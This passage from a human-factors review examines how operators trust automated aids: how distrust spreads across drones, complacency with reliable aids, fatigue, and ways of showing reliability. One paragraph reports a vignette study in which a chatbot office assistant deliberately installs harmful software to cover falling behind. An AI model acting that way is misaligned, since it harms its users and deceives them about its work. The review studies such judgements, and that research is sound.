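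Both accounts can be true, because they seem to rest on different comparisons. Walliser and colleagues probably compared the good drones with the same drones in the group where nothing was wrong. Shaw compared the good drones with the bad one beside them. A single measure can combine the two comparisons:

spread = (trust in good aids when all are good − trust in them beside a bad aid) / (trust in good aids when all are good − trust in the bad aid)

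A spread of 0 means purely component-specific trust, and 1 means purely system-wide trust. Suppose people rate their trust in each of four drones at 90 when all are good. When one is bad, they rate it at 50 and the other three at 80. Trust fell by 10 points for the good drones and 40 for the bad one, so the spread is 10 / 40, or 0.25. People trust the good drones less, as Walliser and colleagues found, but still distinguish them from the bad one, as Shaw found.

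The uniform ratings in the group without information are harder to interpret. Those students could discover a wrong label only by opening the photograph and judging it more accurately than the software. Someone who opened five photographs from the bad drone had a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of seeing no mistakes. Some students may have rated the drones alike because they never found out which one was bad, rather than because they judged the drones as a group.

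The students' greater accuracy with the three perfect drones also does not show that they trusted each one separately, because someone who accepted every label without looking would score 100 percent with those drones and 70 percent with the bad one. How much the students checked each drone is better evidence, and without the information they checked all four about equally.

In a master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had participants monitor two drones flying to their destinations while also managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. The experiment varied reliability (60 or 90 percent) and whether the errors were false alarms or misses. Participants trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other drone had low reliability. Keller and Rice had already combined two aids with a tracking task,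 although Jackson presents the busy, multi-task setting as new. The thesis is more useful as evidence from outside the laboratories of Rice and Shaw that distrust spreads between vehicles.

### Thirteen fighter pilots

The students in these studies had no experience of the job. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested experienced fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* that 13 pilots each flew six missions with four drone wingmen in a realistic cockpit simulator. In four of the missions, one drone made an error, but the pilots did not trust the other drones significantly less as a result.

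The pilots in Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* always knew which drone had failed, unlike the students who had to discover it from photographs. The faulty drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error, after which a battle manager pointed it out over the headset. Each pilot saw only four such errors in 24 flights by individual drones.

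At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one drone to strike a ground target, and the researchers used this choice as a behavioural measure of trust. The choice shows which drone a pilot trusts most, but not how much the pilot trusts the others. A pilot who had become slightly wary of all four would still have to send one, and would sensibly pick one that hadn't lagged. Only the ratings could show a fall in trust across the whole group.

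Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out such a fall. Even though each pilot served as their own comparison, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Lyons himself told Dolan that the result needs replication with other samples and in other settings.

The researchers also tried to make the drones seem different. In some missions all four drones had the same name, SNAKE or LION, and in others there were two of each, with hints that their capabilities differed. This made no significant difference to the pilots' trust, but distrust hadn't spread even between identical drones, so there was no spread for different names to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fights On* (2025) describes another experiment on how the similarity of such drones affects the decisions of a pilot who supervises them.

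### Algorithms and AI agents

Outside aviation, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, used a survey-based experiment to study how seeing one algorithm perform badly affects people's aversion to unrelated ones. According to the summary by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people became less willing to use the unrelated algorithms.

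Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, measured moral judgements rather than use. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, that deliberately installed harmful software as an excuse for falling behind. Participants then thought worse of chatbot or human assistants in general, depending on which they had read about. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and its misconduct lowered opinions of the whole group only when it was an AI. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. If so, naming drones may not be enough to stop an operator from judging them as a group, although judging a chatbot's morals is very different from deciding whether to check a gauge.

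Biswas and colleagues measured how much people's opinion of a single system carries over from one of its tasks to the next. In their experiment, 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. For every 10 points by which a person rated the AI's accuracy higher at the end of one task, the person's starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, people revised their estimates only about half as fast as probability theory recommends.

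Some teams now use AI agents to check the work of other AI agents, so the checking agents, like human operators, must decide how far to trust each aid. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust by how much less an agent checks a teammate's work once that teammate has built up a good record. After one failure, agents running on some models mainly checked the teammate that had failed more, while agents running on others became more cautious toward the whole team. Agents that kept checking everything used more resources to do so and were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust.

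### What pooling costs

Suppose the target aids on four drones each make 100 judgements. One aid is right 60 percent of the time, and each of the other three is right 95 percent of the time. Together they are right in 345 of 400 cases, or 86 percent, and 40 of their 55 errors come from the least reliable aid.

In this simplified example, the operator has time to check some of the judgements, and a check always finds the error if there is one. An operator with component-specific trust checks the bad aid first. One who thinks of the fleet as a single aid that is 86 percent reliable has no reason to prefer any drone, so spreads the checks evenly.

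| Judgements checked | Errors left, bad aid checked first | Errors left, checks spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 55 |
| 100 | 15 | 41 |
| 200 | 10 | 28 |
| 300 | 5 | 14 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 |

The first 100 checks remove 40 errors if the operator aims them at the bad aid, but only about 14 if the operator spreads them across the aids. An operator who spreads them out would need 291 checks instead of 100 to get down to 15 errors. At five seconds per check, that takes about 24 minutes instead of 8.

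An operator may instead have to choose between following an aid and judging without help. An operator who pools the aids' reliability compares their own accuracy with 86 percent and makes one choice for the whole fleet, while one who rates each aid separately follows the three good aids and judges the fourth drone's images without help.

| Operator's own accuracy | Choice when pooling | Errors in 400 when pooling | Errors in 400 when judging each aid separately |
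|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Follow all four aids | 55 | 35 |
| 90% | Ignore all four aids | 40 | 25 |

The more skilled operator does worse by giving up three good aids, the harm called "pull-down", while the less skilled one does worse by following the bad aid, because the good ones make it look better than it is. Researchers have concentrated on the first problem, but the students who rated all four drones about equally were also at risk of the second. Pooling does no harm if the operator is better than all four aids or worse than all four, since the best choice is then the same for each aid.

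### When pooling makes sense

The calculation assumes that the operator knows how reliable each aid is. In practice, an operator has to estimate this from a few observations, and the performance of the other aids can be useful evidence. One drone's mistakes are evidence that the others are unreliable if they all run the faulty software, but not if the cause is a dirty lens on that drone.

Suppose an aid that was 95 percent reliable falls to 60, and the operator thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the cause is shared. If it is, the other aids have also fallen to 60. Their expected reliability is then

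0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 60 = 86 percent

The pooling operator believes this about the good drones, so the opinion is reasonable for someone who has just seen the first aid fail, but not once the other drones have kept up a good record under the same conditions.

The beta-binomial model is a standard statistical method for weighing an aid's own record against the fleet's. Biswas and colleagues use it as their benchmark for how people should revise their beliefs.

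estimate = (k × fleet average + number of correct judgements) / (k + number of judgements checked)

The constant k says how many judgements the fleet average is worth, and it depends on how much the aids differ:

k = fleet average × (1 − fleet average) / variance between aids − 1

For the fleet in the example, the variance is 0.023 and k is about 4. Suppose the operator has checked five of the bad aid's judgements and found three correct. The estimate of its reliability is (4 × 0.86 + 3) / 9, or about 72 percent, roughly halfway between the fleet's average and the aid's record of 60 percent. After 50 checks with 30 correct, it is 62 percent. The fleet average should therefore strongly influence the estimate early in a mission and barely affect it later. If the aids' reliabilities differed by a standard deviation of only two percentage points, k would be about 295, and the same five checks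 would leave the estimate at 86 percent.

Someone who has seen four identical gauges for a few minutes may reasonably expect their aids to be about equally good. That expectation becomes a mistake once evidence against it has built up, or once the experimenter has told the participant how accurate each aid is. People in the four-gauge experiment kept pooling even with information and feedback, which is better evidence of a real bias than the pooling itself. Real operators may also be slow to distinguish the aids if they revise their opinions at half the proper speed, as participants did in the study by Biswas and colleagues.

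An operator who has little experience with a drone can also learn from colleagues. *TIP* (2023), a mathematical model for teams of several people and several robots, bases a person's trust in a robot on both direct and indirect experience. Learning from a colleague helps if what the colleague has learned is accurate, but it is also another way for distrust to spread.

Sometimes the operator can't tell the aids apart. If four drones use the same tone and nothing on the screen shows which one sounded it, the operator can judge the tone only by the record of the whole fleet. Robot swarms, in which each robot moves according to what its nearest neighbours do, are a similar case. The operator directs the swarm as a unit, so it is appropriate to judge it as a whole. Yet in the online experiment in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, people were less willing to rely on a swarm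 the more it had degraded, even after the researchers accounted for how well it found targets. Participants also thought that more degraded swarms were worse at finding targets, so the visible damage seems to have lowered their trust more than the swarm's results justified.

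## Highly reliable aids, long missions and failures that go unnoticed

One faulty aid can make operators distrust the good aids and check them too much. But operators stop checking an aid that has nearly always been right, and may not notice when it makes an error. Psychologists call this complacency. A related problem, automation bias, is following an aid's wrong advice without looking at the evidence against it. An operator with four drones could show complacency by not checking a gauge whose alarm has missed a fault, and automation bias by approving a strike on a friendly tank because the software marked it as hostile.

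### When leaving an aid unchecked is sensible

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed complacency mainly to how people divide their attention. In experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the gauges. They missed many of the automation's failures, especially when its reliability had stayed constant, but had little trouble noticing them when the gauges were their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, and that both experts and beginners show it.

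A busy person may have good reason not to check. If R is the aid's reliability and a check always finds an error when there is one, then a check is worth its time when

(1 − R) × cost of an uncaught error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes 5 seconds and an uncaught error adds 300 seconds of work. Checking then saves time on average if the aid is wrong more than once in 60 judgements, which means a reliability below 98.3 percent. If the operator is busy and each second taken from other tasks does three times as much harm, the check counts as 15 seconds and is worthwhile only if the aid is less than 95 percent reliable. The operator should therefore check an aid that is right 97 percent of the time during a quiet period but not during a busy one.

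Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that an experimenter who sees a participant overlook a failure can't conclude that the participant was complacent without first working out how often an ideal operator would have looked. Parasuraman and Manzey's definition of complacency likewise requires that the person monitor less often than some standard or optimal rate, and that performance visibly suffer as a result. Few experiments fully meet this requirement, because calculating the optimal rate requires a numerical penalty for each missed failure and each interrupted task, and participants are usually given no such figures.

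### One miss and one false alarm in forty minutes

Most of the aids in the drone experiments made mistakes every few minutes. Foroughi and colleagues (2023) tested one that almost never did. Seventy-three people spent 40 minutes monitoring three video feeds in which automation searched for targets. The automation made two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34 percent of participants caught the miss, and 67 percent caught the false alarm.

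The difference fits Dixon and colleagues' suggestion that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. Each participant encountered only one error of each kind, so the percentages are uncertain by about 11 points either way, but this is too little to explain the gap between them.

Participants who missed the errors trusted the automation more afterwards, while those who noticed them trusted it less. An operator who overlooks a failure may therefore check even less in future. Everyone monitored the same nearly perfect feeds, so the experiment can't show how many of the misses came from relying on the automation. People searching by hand might also have overlooked a single target in 40 minutes.

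Wickens, Clegg, Vieane and Sebok (2015) did include people without an aid. Their participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system, and two groups first completed several trials with an aid whose advice was always right. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group no advice and the other group wrong advice. While the aid worked, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Its failure worsened all three. Missing advice slowed diagnosis and made it somewhat less accurate, while wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

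This ranking can be reconciled with the finding that alarm misses are harder to spot than false alarms. Someone diagnosing a fault knows there is a problem to solve and can see that the advice is missing. But a drone operator whose fault alarm misses an overheating engine hears nothing, just as when the engine is fine. Missing advice is therefore relatively harmless only if the operator has another way of knowing that a decision is due.

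Each participant can experience a first failure only once, and afterward knows that the aid can fail. Researchers therefore can't collect dozens of first-failure observations from each person, as they can collect dozens of ordinary failures with a 60 percent reliable alarm. Experiments that average over many failures mostly measure how people treat an aid they already know to be imperfect, so they probably underestimate the harm done by the first failure.

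### Fewer errors, but a smaller share caught

An aid's total benefit can keep rising as it becomes more reliable, even though the operator gets worse at catching its errors. The table below assumes that operators check fewer of the aid's judgements as it improves, and choose which ones to check at random. The checking rates are invented for illustration.

| Aid's reliability | Errors per 1,000 judgements | Judgements checked | Errors that get through | Checking time at 5 seconds each |
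|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 60% | 80 | 50 min |
| 95% | 50 | 30% | 35 | 25 min |
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 9 | 8 min |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2 min |

The number of errors that get through falls from 80 in the top row to 1 in the bottom row, and the operator saves 48 minutes. But the chance of catching any particular error falls from 60 to 2 percent. The most reliable aid would therefore look best in a study of ordinary performance and worst in a study of what happens when the aid fails.

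A more reliable aid can also lead to more uncaught errors if the operator checks it less. An operator who checks 90 percent of the judgements of a 95 percent reliable aid misses 5 errors in 1,000 judgements. If the aid becomes 99 percent reliable and the operator checks only 10 percent of its judgements, 9 errors get through. The operator makes 800 fewer checks and saves 67 minutes, which may or may not be worth four more errors.

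### What 18 experiments found about more automation

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) examined a similar trade-off, but they varied how much of the job the automation did instead of how reliable it was. They divided a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation has a higher degree if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage. A fault alarm on a drone analyses information, while RoboLeader also suggests an action. The researchers hypothesised that a higher degree of automation improves routine work but leaves people worse off when the automation fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

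They collected 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, they ranked the conditions within each experiment, giving tied ranks to conditions that didn't differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (performance gets worse with every step up in automation) to 1 (it improves with every step). The table shows the average tau across experiments.

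| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Concurrent task, routine conditions | 8 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The evidence is strongest that more automation improves performance in routine operation, where 12 of the 16 experiments found better performance and only one found worse. The evidence that more automation worsens performance after a breakdown is weaker. Five of the nine experiments found this effect, and the reported p-value of 0.03 is one-sided, so it would be about 0.06 in a two-sided test. The loss of situation awareness has a two-sided p-value of about 0.10, and two of the 11 experiments found that awareness improved.

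The evidence on workload is weaker than the published p-value of 0.056 suggests. The test statistic, a t of −1.28 from 12 experiments, corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.11. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments and rose in two.

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for the point at which more automation seriously harms performance after a breakdown. Six experiments compared degrees of automation on either side of the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. In these, the correlation (tau) between degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. They concluded that people recover badly once the automation chooses the action, and they advised keeping people involved in decisions wherever recovery matters.

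This finding has become a common argument for aids that inform the operator without recommending an action. But judging from the published individual results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both, and two of the three co-wrote the meta-analysis. The boundary may be real, but a correlation of −0.90 from two related experiments can't establish it.

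The meta-analysis also does not show directly what happens as reliability rises. In its breakdown condition, the automation stopped completely and people did the task by hand. This tests their skill and their knowledge of the current situation, but not whether they would have noticed a subtle error. None of the experiments gave participants practice with failures in advance, although such training can change how people use automation.

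### Two hours with four drones

Complacency should grow during a long mission if tired operators save effort by leaving more to the aid. Neubauer and colleagues (2012) found some support for this in a driving simulator, where tired drivers were more likely to switch on automated driving. Wohleber and colleagues tested whether drone operators would behave the same way.

The researchers trained 131 psychology students for about an hour, and then each student supervised four simulated drones for two hours. Automation planned all the routes. The students answered messages, looked out for unidentified aircraft and did other small jobs, about two tasks a minute in total. The researchers kept the workload low on purpose, to produce the fatigue that comes from boredom.

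Two surveillance tasks had top priority. In the easier one, the student counted the green diamonds among other shapes on a map, and the aid highlighted one of eight possible answers. In the harder one, the aid marked the tanks it had classified as hostile, and the student had to authorise or refuse a strike. Friendly and hostile tanks differed only slightly in their proportions and gun length. The student had to confirm or change the aid's recommendation within 30 seconds on the easier task and 20 seconds on the harder one.

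The aids were right 86.7 percent of the time for 67 students and 60 percent of the time for the other 64. Each task had 60 images, so the more reliable aid made about 8 errors per task and the less reliable one made 24. No group worked without an aid, so the experiment can't show whether either aid was worth having.

Students with the better aids were more accurate on both tasks (p ≤ 0.002) and reported a lower workload (32 compared with 40, out of 100). The table shows how accuracy on the tank task changed relative to the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations.

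| Minutes into the mission | 15–30 | 30–45 | 45–60 | 60–75 | 75–90 | 90–105 | 105–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.7% reliable aid | −0.79 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.47 | −1.02 | −0.37 | 0.12 |
| 60% reliable aid | −0.29 | 0.05 | −0.62 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.99 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell further and for longer with the 60 percent aid. In ordinary laboratory tests of sustained attention, most of the decline comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes, but here accuracy did not fall much until after about 45. Both groups recovered completely in the last 15 minutes. Wohleber and colleagues think students tried harder at the end because the map showed the drones approaching their destinations.

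Differences between the images may have caused some of the ups and downs in performance. Each 15-minute block contained only seven to nine images per task, and the aid's reliability also varied slightly from block to block. On the counting task, both groups got much worse in the second and fourth blocks and better in the third. A few difficult images would produce that pattern, but fatigue wouldn't. Difficult images could also explain some of the dips in the tank task, although the much deeper fall with the 60 percent aid in the seventh block is harder to explain this way.

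### Did people use the poor aid less as time passed?

On the tank task, students agreed with both aids less often as the mission went on, and agreement with the 60 percent aid fell more sharply. The counting task showed no clear trend. Students agreed with the aids more often than the aids were right at the start, and less often than they were right by the end. The researchers had predicted the opposite for tired operators. They suggest that judging the aid's advice is itself a task, and that tired people dropped it.

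The measure can't fully support that explanation. Wohleber and colleagues counted a student as depending on the aid whenever the student confirmed its recommendation, but a student who ignores the aid will also agree with it much of the time. If A is how often such a student is right on a two-choice question, then

agreement = R × A + (1 − R) × (1 − A)

A student who ignores the aid and is right 90 percent of the time would still agree with 79 percent of the 86.7 percent aid's recommendations. If fatigue lowers the student's accuracy to 70 percent, agreement falls to 65 percent. With the 60 percent aid, the same loss of accuracy lowers agreement only from 58 to 54 percent. The steeper decline with the poorer aid is therefore better evidence that people were relying on it less, while the decline with the better aid could have happened just because they got worse at telling tanks apart.

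Wohleber and colleagues' experiment is partly reassuring about complacency, since two hours of boredom didn't make students rely more on an aid that was mostly right. But the aid made about one error every seven or eight images, which frequently reminded students to be careful, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have treated an aid that was right 99 percent of the time. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, a heavy workload had also tended to make people use the automation less, which doesn't fit well with the idea that overloaded people depend on automation too much.

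Students also became much less engaged over the two hours (d = 1.31), but not more distressed. Both groups let more images expire unanswered after the first 45 minutes, whichever aid they had.

Conscientious students reported less distress, and students who scored high on neuroticism reported more, but neither trait predicted accuracy, use of the aid or the number of images ignored. During the second hour, more distressed students tended to be less accurate on the tank task with the 60 percent aid and more accurate with the other aid. The researchers measured distress after the mission, so doing badly may have caused it.

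Wohleber and colleagues also write that distressed students ignored more images, but the coefficients in their table have the opposite sign. The table also contradicts the text on whether engaged students counted diamonds more accurately. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the link between distress and ignored images is too uncertain to use in selecting operators.

### Twenty-four hours without sleep

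Military operators may be tired from working through the night as well as from boredom. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept trained military personnel awake for about 24 hours while they searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats. Unmanned vehicles collect such images, and operators inspect them afterwards. An automated aid drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and the operator accepted or rejected each circle.

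The analysis covered 36 people, who each did four sessions, starting at about 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. They worked without the aid in one of the first two sessions and with it in the other three. While they were rested, the aid made no detectable difference to accuracy, and they found 79 percent of the main targets with or without it.

| With the aid | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
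|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Correct cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Time taken | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Tired operators found as many targets as rested ones and responded to the aid's cues in much the same way. But they trusted the aid less, and their confidence ratings became less reliable indicators of whether they were right. The decline came from false alarms, which operators rated with an average confidence of 2.1 out of 5 when rested and 2.5 the next morning. Commanders use these ratings to decide what to send to investigate a possible threat.

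The stable detection rate doesn't show that the aid protects people from fatigue. No one worked without the aid while tired, and Smith and colleagues found in an earlier study that operators without an aid also kept up their performance through the night. They credit training and practice. The tired sessions always came last, so practice could have hidden some effect of fatigue, and trust may have fallen because operators had seen more of the aid's errors. Each set of images contained only five main targets, so each miss lowered an operator's score for the session by 20 percentage points.

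The aid's hit and false-alarm rates are secret, so this experiment can't be placed on the reliability scale. Operators accepted about a quarter of the wrong cues in every session, whether or not they were rested, so lack of sleep wasn't the main reason they followed bad advice.

People tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare, according to research that Smith and colleagues review, and real sea-floor surveys often contain no threat at all. Monitoring a near-perfect aid also poses this problem. An aid's errors become rarer as it improves, so operators may stop looking for them even before they have decided to trust it.

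### Fewer looks at each drone

With more vehicles, each one gets less of the operator's checking time. If N is the number of drones, t is the time per look and f is the share of the operator's time available for looking at gauges, then

time between looks at the same drone = N × t / f

The table covers only failures the alarm misses, and assumes each drone has 10 of these in 100 hours of flight. It also assumes that each look takes 5 seconds, that the operator can spare 20 percent of the time for looking, and that a failure stays visible for 30 seconds, as in the Illinois simulator.

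| Drones | Time between looks | Chance of seeing the failure in time | Unseen failures per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 s | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 50 s | 60% | 8 |
| 4 | 100 s | 30% | 28 |
| 10 | 250 s | 12% | 88 |

Going from two drones to four doubles the number of failures but more than triples the number the operator doesn't see. With four drones, the alarm would have to miss only about a third as many failures to bring the unseen ones back to 8.

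A better alarm would probably also lead the operator to check the gauges less often. Under the checking rule, each look is worth less because it is less likely to find a failure, and each second is worth more to someone supervising four drones. If the operator cut the time spent on gauges from 20 percent to 5, the interval between looks at the same drone would grow to 400 seconds, and the chance of seeing a 30-second failure would fall to under 8 percent. The operator would then miss about 11 failures per 100 hours instead of 8, but would free 15 percent of their total time for the video.

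## Telling the operator how reliable the aid is

Some operators check a reliable aid too often or an unreliable one too rarely, possibly because they don't know how often the aid is right. A designer could tell them its accuracy rate, or show them how it arrived at each piece of advice so they can judge the advice themselves. Researchers call the second approach transparency.

### Showing how the aid reached its advice

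In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions. Each mission offered two vehicles, which could be aircraft, ground vehicles or boats. Participants compared them on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them, and the weight of each criterion changed from mission to mission. Hazards on a vehicle's path, such as thunderstorms, changed its scores. Software called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B, and participants had 60 seconds to choose.

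The Recommender was 65 percent reliable for half of the participants and 90 percent reliable for the rest. It erred by leaving out a hazard or miscalculating its effect. Everyone saw a table showing which vehicle was better on each criterion and a bar graph of the final scores. Half of each group also saw which hazards the software had counted and how much each had added or subtracted, so they could spot an omitted hazard by its missing symbol.

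Participants also had to say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only when a participant correctly chose Plan A and correctly judged whether the information was accurate. Each column in the table averages over the other variable.

| | Less explanation | More explanation | 65% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 88% | 94% | 88% | 93% |
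| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s | 17.2 s | 14.3 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Trust (1 to 5) | No significant difference | No significant difference | 2.30 | 3.14 |

When Plan A was right, people given less explanation had a much lower hit rate with the 65 percent reliable Recommender than with the 90 percent reliable one (d = 1.06). With more explanation, the difference was not significant.

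The fuller explanation did not have the same effect on wrong plans. People who had it rejected 76 percent of the wrong plans from the 65 percent reliable Recommender but only 65 percent of those from the 90 percent reliable one. With less explanation, people rejected 67 percent of the more reliable Recommender's wrong plans, so the extra detail didn't help them catch its rare errors. Gegoff and colleagues suspect people looked at the explanation less carefully once they knew the software was usually right, which would mean they were complacent about the explanation as well as the advice.

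Each person's rejection rate for wrong plans from the 90 percent Recommender is based on at most 12 cases, though, because it gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions and still proposed the right vehicle on some of them. People probably still accepted fewer wrong plans from the more reliable software. If all of the inaccurate information had led to wrong plans, people with the fuller explanation would have accepted about 10 of 42 wrong plans from the 65 percent Recommender and 4 of 12 from the 90 percent one.

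The hit rate is also hard to interpret, because participants could miss a hit either by rejecting a good plan or by accepting it and misjudging the information behind it. The fuller display made errors in the information easier to see, so part of the gain may have come from spotting errors rather than from accepting more good advice. The reliability figures also describe the information rather than the recommendations, so the 65 percent Recommender may have proposed the right vehicle more than 65 percent of the time. The figures therefore can't be compared directly with the 70 percent threshold. The experiment also had no group without an aid.

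Gegoff and colleagues know of only two earlier experiments that varied both reliability and explanation. In one, with a simulated swarm that was 70 or 90 percent reliable, explanation improved people's accuracy but did not specifically compensate for low reliability. In the other, with an autonomous squad member that was 67 or 100 percent reliable, explanation had no effect and reliability affected only trust.

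### Learning an aid's reliability from experience

Operators might not need a figure or an explanation if they could learn an aid's reliability by using it. Researchers at the University of Michigan studied this learning in a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. Participants steered with a joystick on one display and searched the drones' photographs on another, seeing only one display at a time. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes a version in which each trial brought four new photographs, and any threat was a single person in one of them. A detector showed a red bar on the steering display if it found a threat and a green bar if it didn't. It gave one result for all four photographs, so operators had one aid to learn about rather than one per drone.

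Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, analysed 39 people who did 100 trials each, with detectors that were 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable. Participants rated their trust after every trial. Guo and Yang model the rating with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each correct judgement by the detector adds a fixed amount to α, and each error adds a fixed amount to β. Guo and Yang estimated both amounts for every participant, and for most people the amount for an error was larger. In one illustration they use 20 for a correct judgement and 50 for an error. The table shows how those values change the trust of someone at 80 percent early in the mission, and of someone at 80 percent after much more experience.

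| | Early (α = 80, β = 20) | Later (α = 800, β = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after a correct judgement | 83% | 80.4% |
| Trust after an error | 53% | 76% |

An early error lowers trust by 27 points, and a late one lowers it by 4. This matches most people's ratings, which varied at first and then settled.

People don't have to be biased for errors to move trust more than successes. Someone who gave both the same weight of 20 would still fall from 80 to 67 percent after an early error and rise only to 83 percent after a success. An error by a mostly reliable aid is more surprising than a success, so it should change the person's opinion more. The bias is the extra weight, and its effect lasts. If r is the aid's reliability, trust in the illustration eventually settles at

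(20 × r) / (20 × r + 50 × (1 − r))

If failures affect trust more than successes do, trust would settle at 78 percent for a 90 percent reliable aid, 62 percent for an 80 percent one and 48 percent for a 70 percent one. With equal weights, it would match the aid's reliability. An operator who learned only from experience might therefore trust an aid less than it deserves, and telling the operator the aid's reliability could correct this. However, a trust rating is not an estimate of probability, and someone who rates trust at 48 may still know that the aid is usually right.

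Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types: people whose trust followed the model, "oscillators" whose trust fluctuated widely, and "disbelievers" who reported very low trust throughout. One of the two sorting criteria was how well the model fitted, so who counts as the first type depends partly on the model. Still, disbelievers who discount a hundred trials of experience may also discount a printed reliability percentage.

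Schuler used the same simulator and found that average trust hardly changed during the experiment, although people changed how they used the detector. Rises in some people's trust may have cancelled out falls in other people's.

Trust also depends on whether the person's own answers turn out to be right. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people memorise pictures and then pick the familiar one from each of 40 pairs. Participants chose, saw the recommendation of an aid that was 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable, chose again, and learned whether their final answer was right. An error by the aid lowered trust more when the final answer was wrong. Correct advice raised trust more when the person's first choice had been wrong. Two operators with identical aids could therefore end up trusting them differently because one overruled bad advice and the other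 followed it.

The researchers set the lowest reliability at 70 percent because of the Wickens and Dixon threshold. Neither this experiment nor the data that Guo and Yang used can show how trust in a less reliable aid develops.

### Which figure to show

A designer can disclose an aid's reliability using several different figures. Schuler's dissertation reanalysed an earlier Michigan experiment in which 60 people used the four-drone simulator with two detectors, for 50 trials each. One group saw the detector's overall reliability, another saw its hit rate and correct-rejection rate, and a third saw its predictive values for alerts and for silences. The first table gives these figures for each detector, calculated from its counts of hits and errors.

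| | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 74% | 90% |
| Hit rate | 87% | 93% |
| Correct-rejection rate | 69% | 89% |
| Alerts that are true | 54% | 78% |
| Silences that are correct | 92% | 97% |

The second shows what people did in the last 25 trials with each detector. The score combines steering and threat detection.

| Detector and figure shown | Alerts checked | Silences checked | Score |
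|---|---|---|---|
| 74%, overall reliability | 68% | 49% | 265 |
| 74%, hit and correct-rejection rates | 65% | 64% | 256 |
| 74%, predictive values | 74% | 14% | 278 |
| 90%, overall reliability | 45% | 18% | 297 |
| 90%, hit and correct-rejection rates | 47% | 40% | 285 |
| 90%, predictive values | 35% | 11% | 309 |

People who saw predictive values scored best with both detectors, and the type of reliability figure shown had a significant effect on scores (p = 0.03). People shown predictive values scored about 23 points higher than those shown hit and correct-rejection rates. Increasing the detector's reliability from 74 to 90 percent raised scores by about 31 points.

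The checking rates suggest why. With the 74 percent detector, alerts were correct only slightly more than half the time, but silences were nearly always correct. People who saw the predictive values checked most alerts and left the silences alone, while those who saw the other rates checked both equally often. An 87 percent hit rate and a 69 percent correct-rejection rate can easily make alerts seem more trustworthy than silences, although they were less so. Schuler reports that Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) also gave people an aid's hit and correct-rejection rates and found no improvement in performance.

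Schuler then compared showing people predictive values with showing them no figure. Each group had 26 people, and the detector was 70 percent reliable over 100 trials. One group saw the predictive values as percentages. Another saw them as frequencies, such as 40 true alerts out of 60, because people often reason better with counts. Schuler cites a study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) in which 48 physicians worked out predictive values correctly in 10 percent of cases when given probabilities and in 46 percent when given frequencies.

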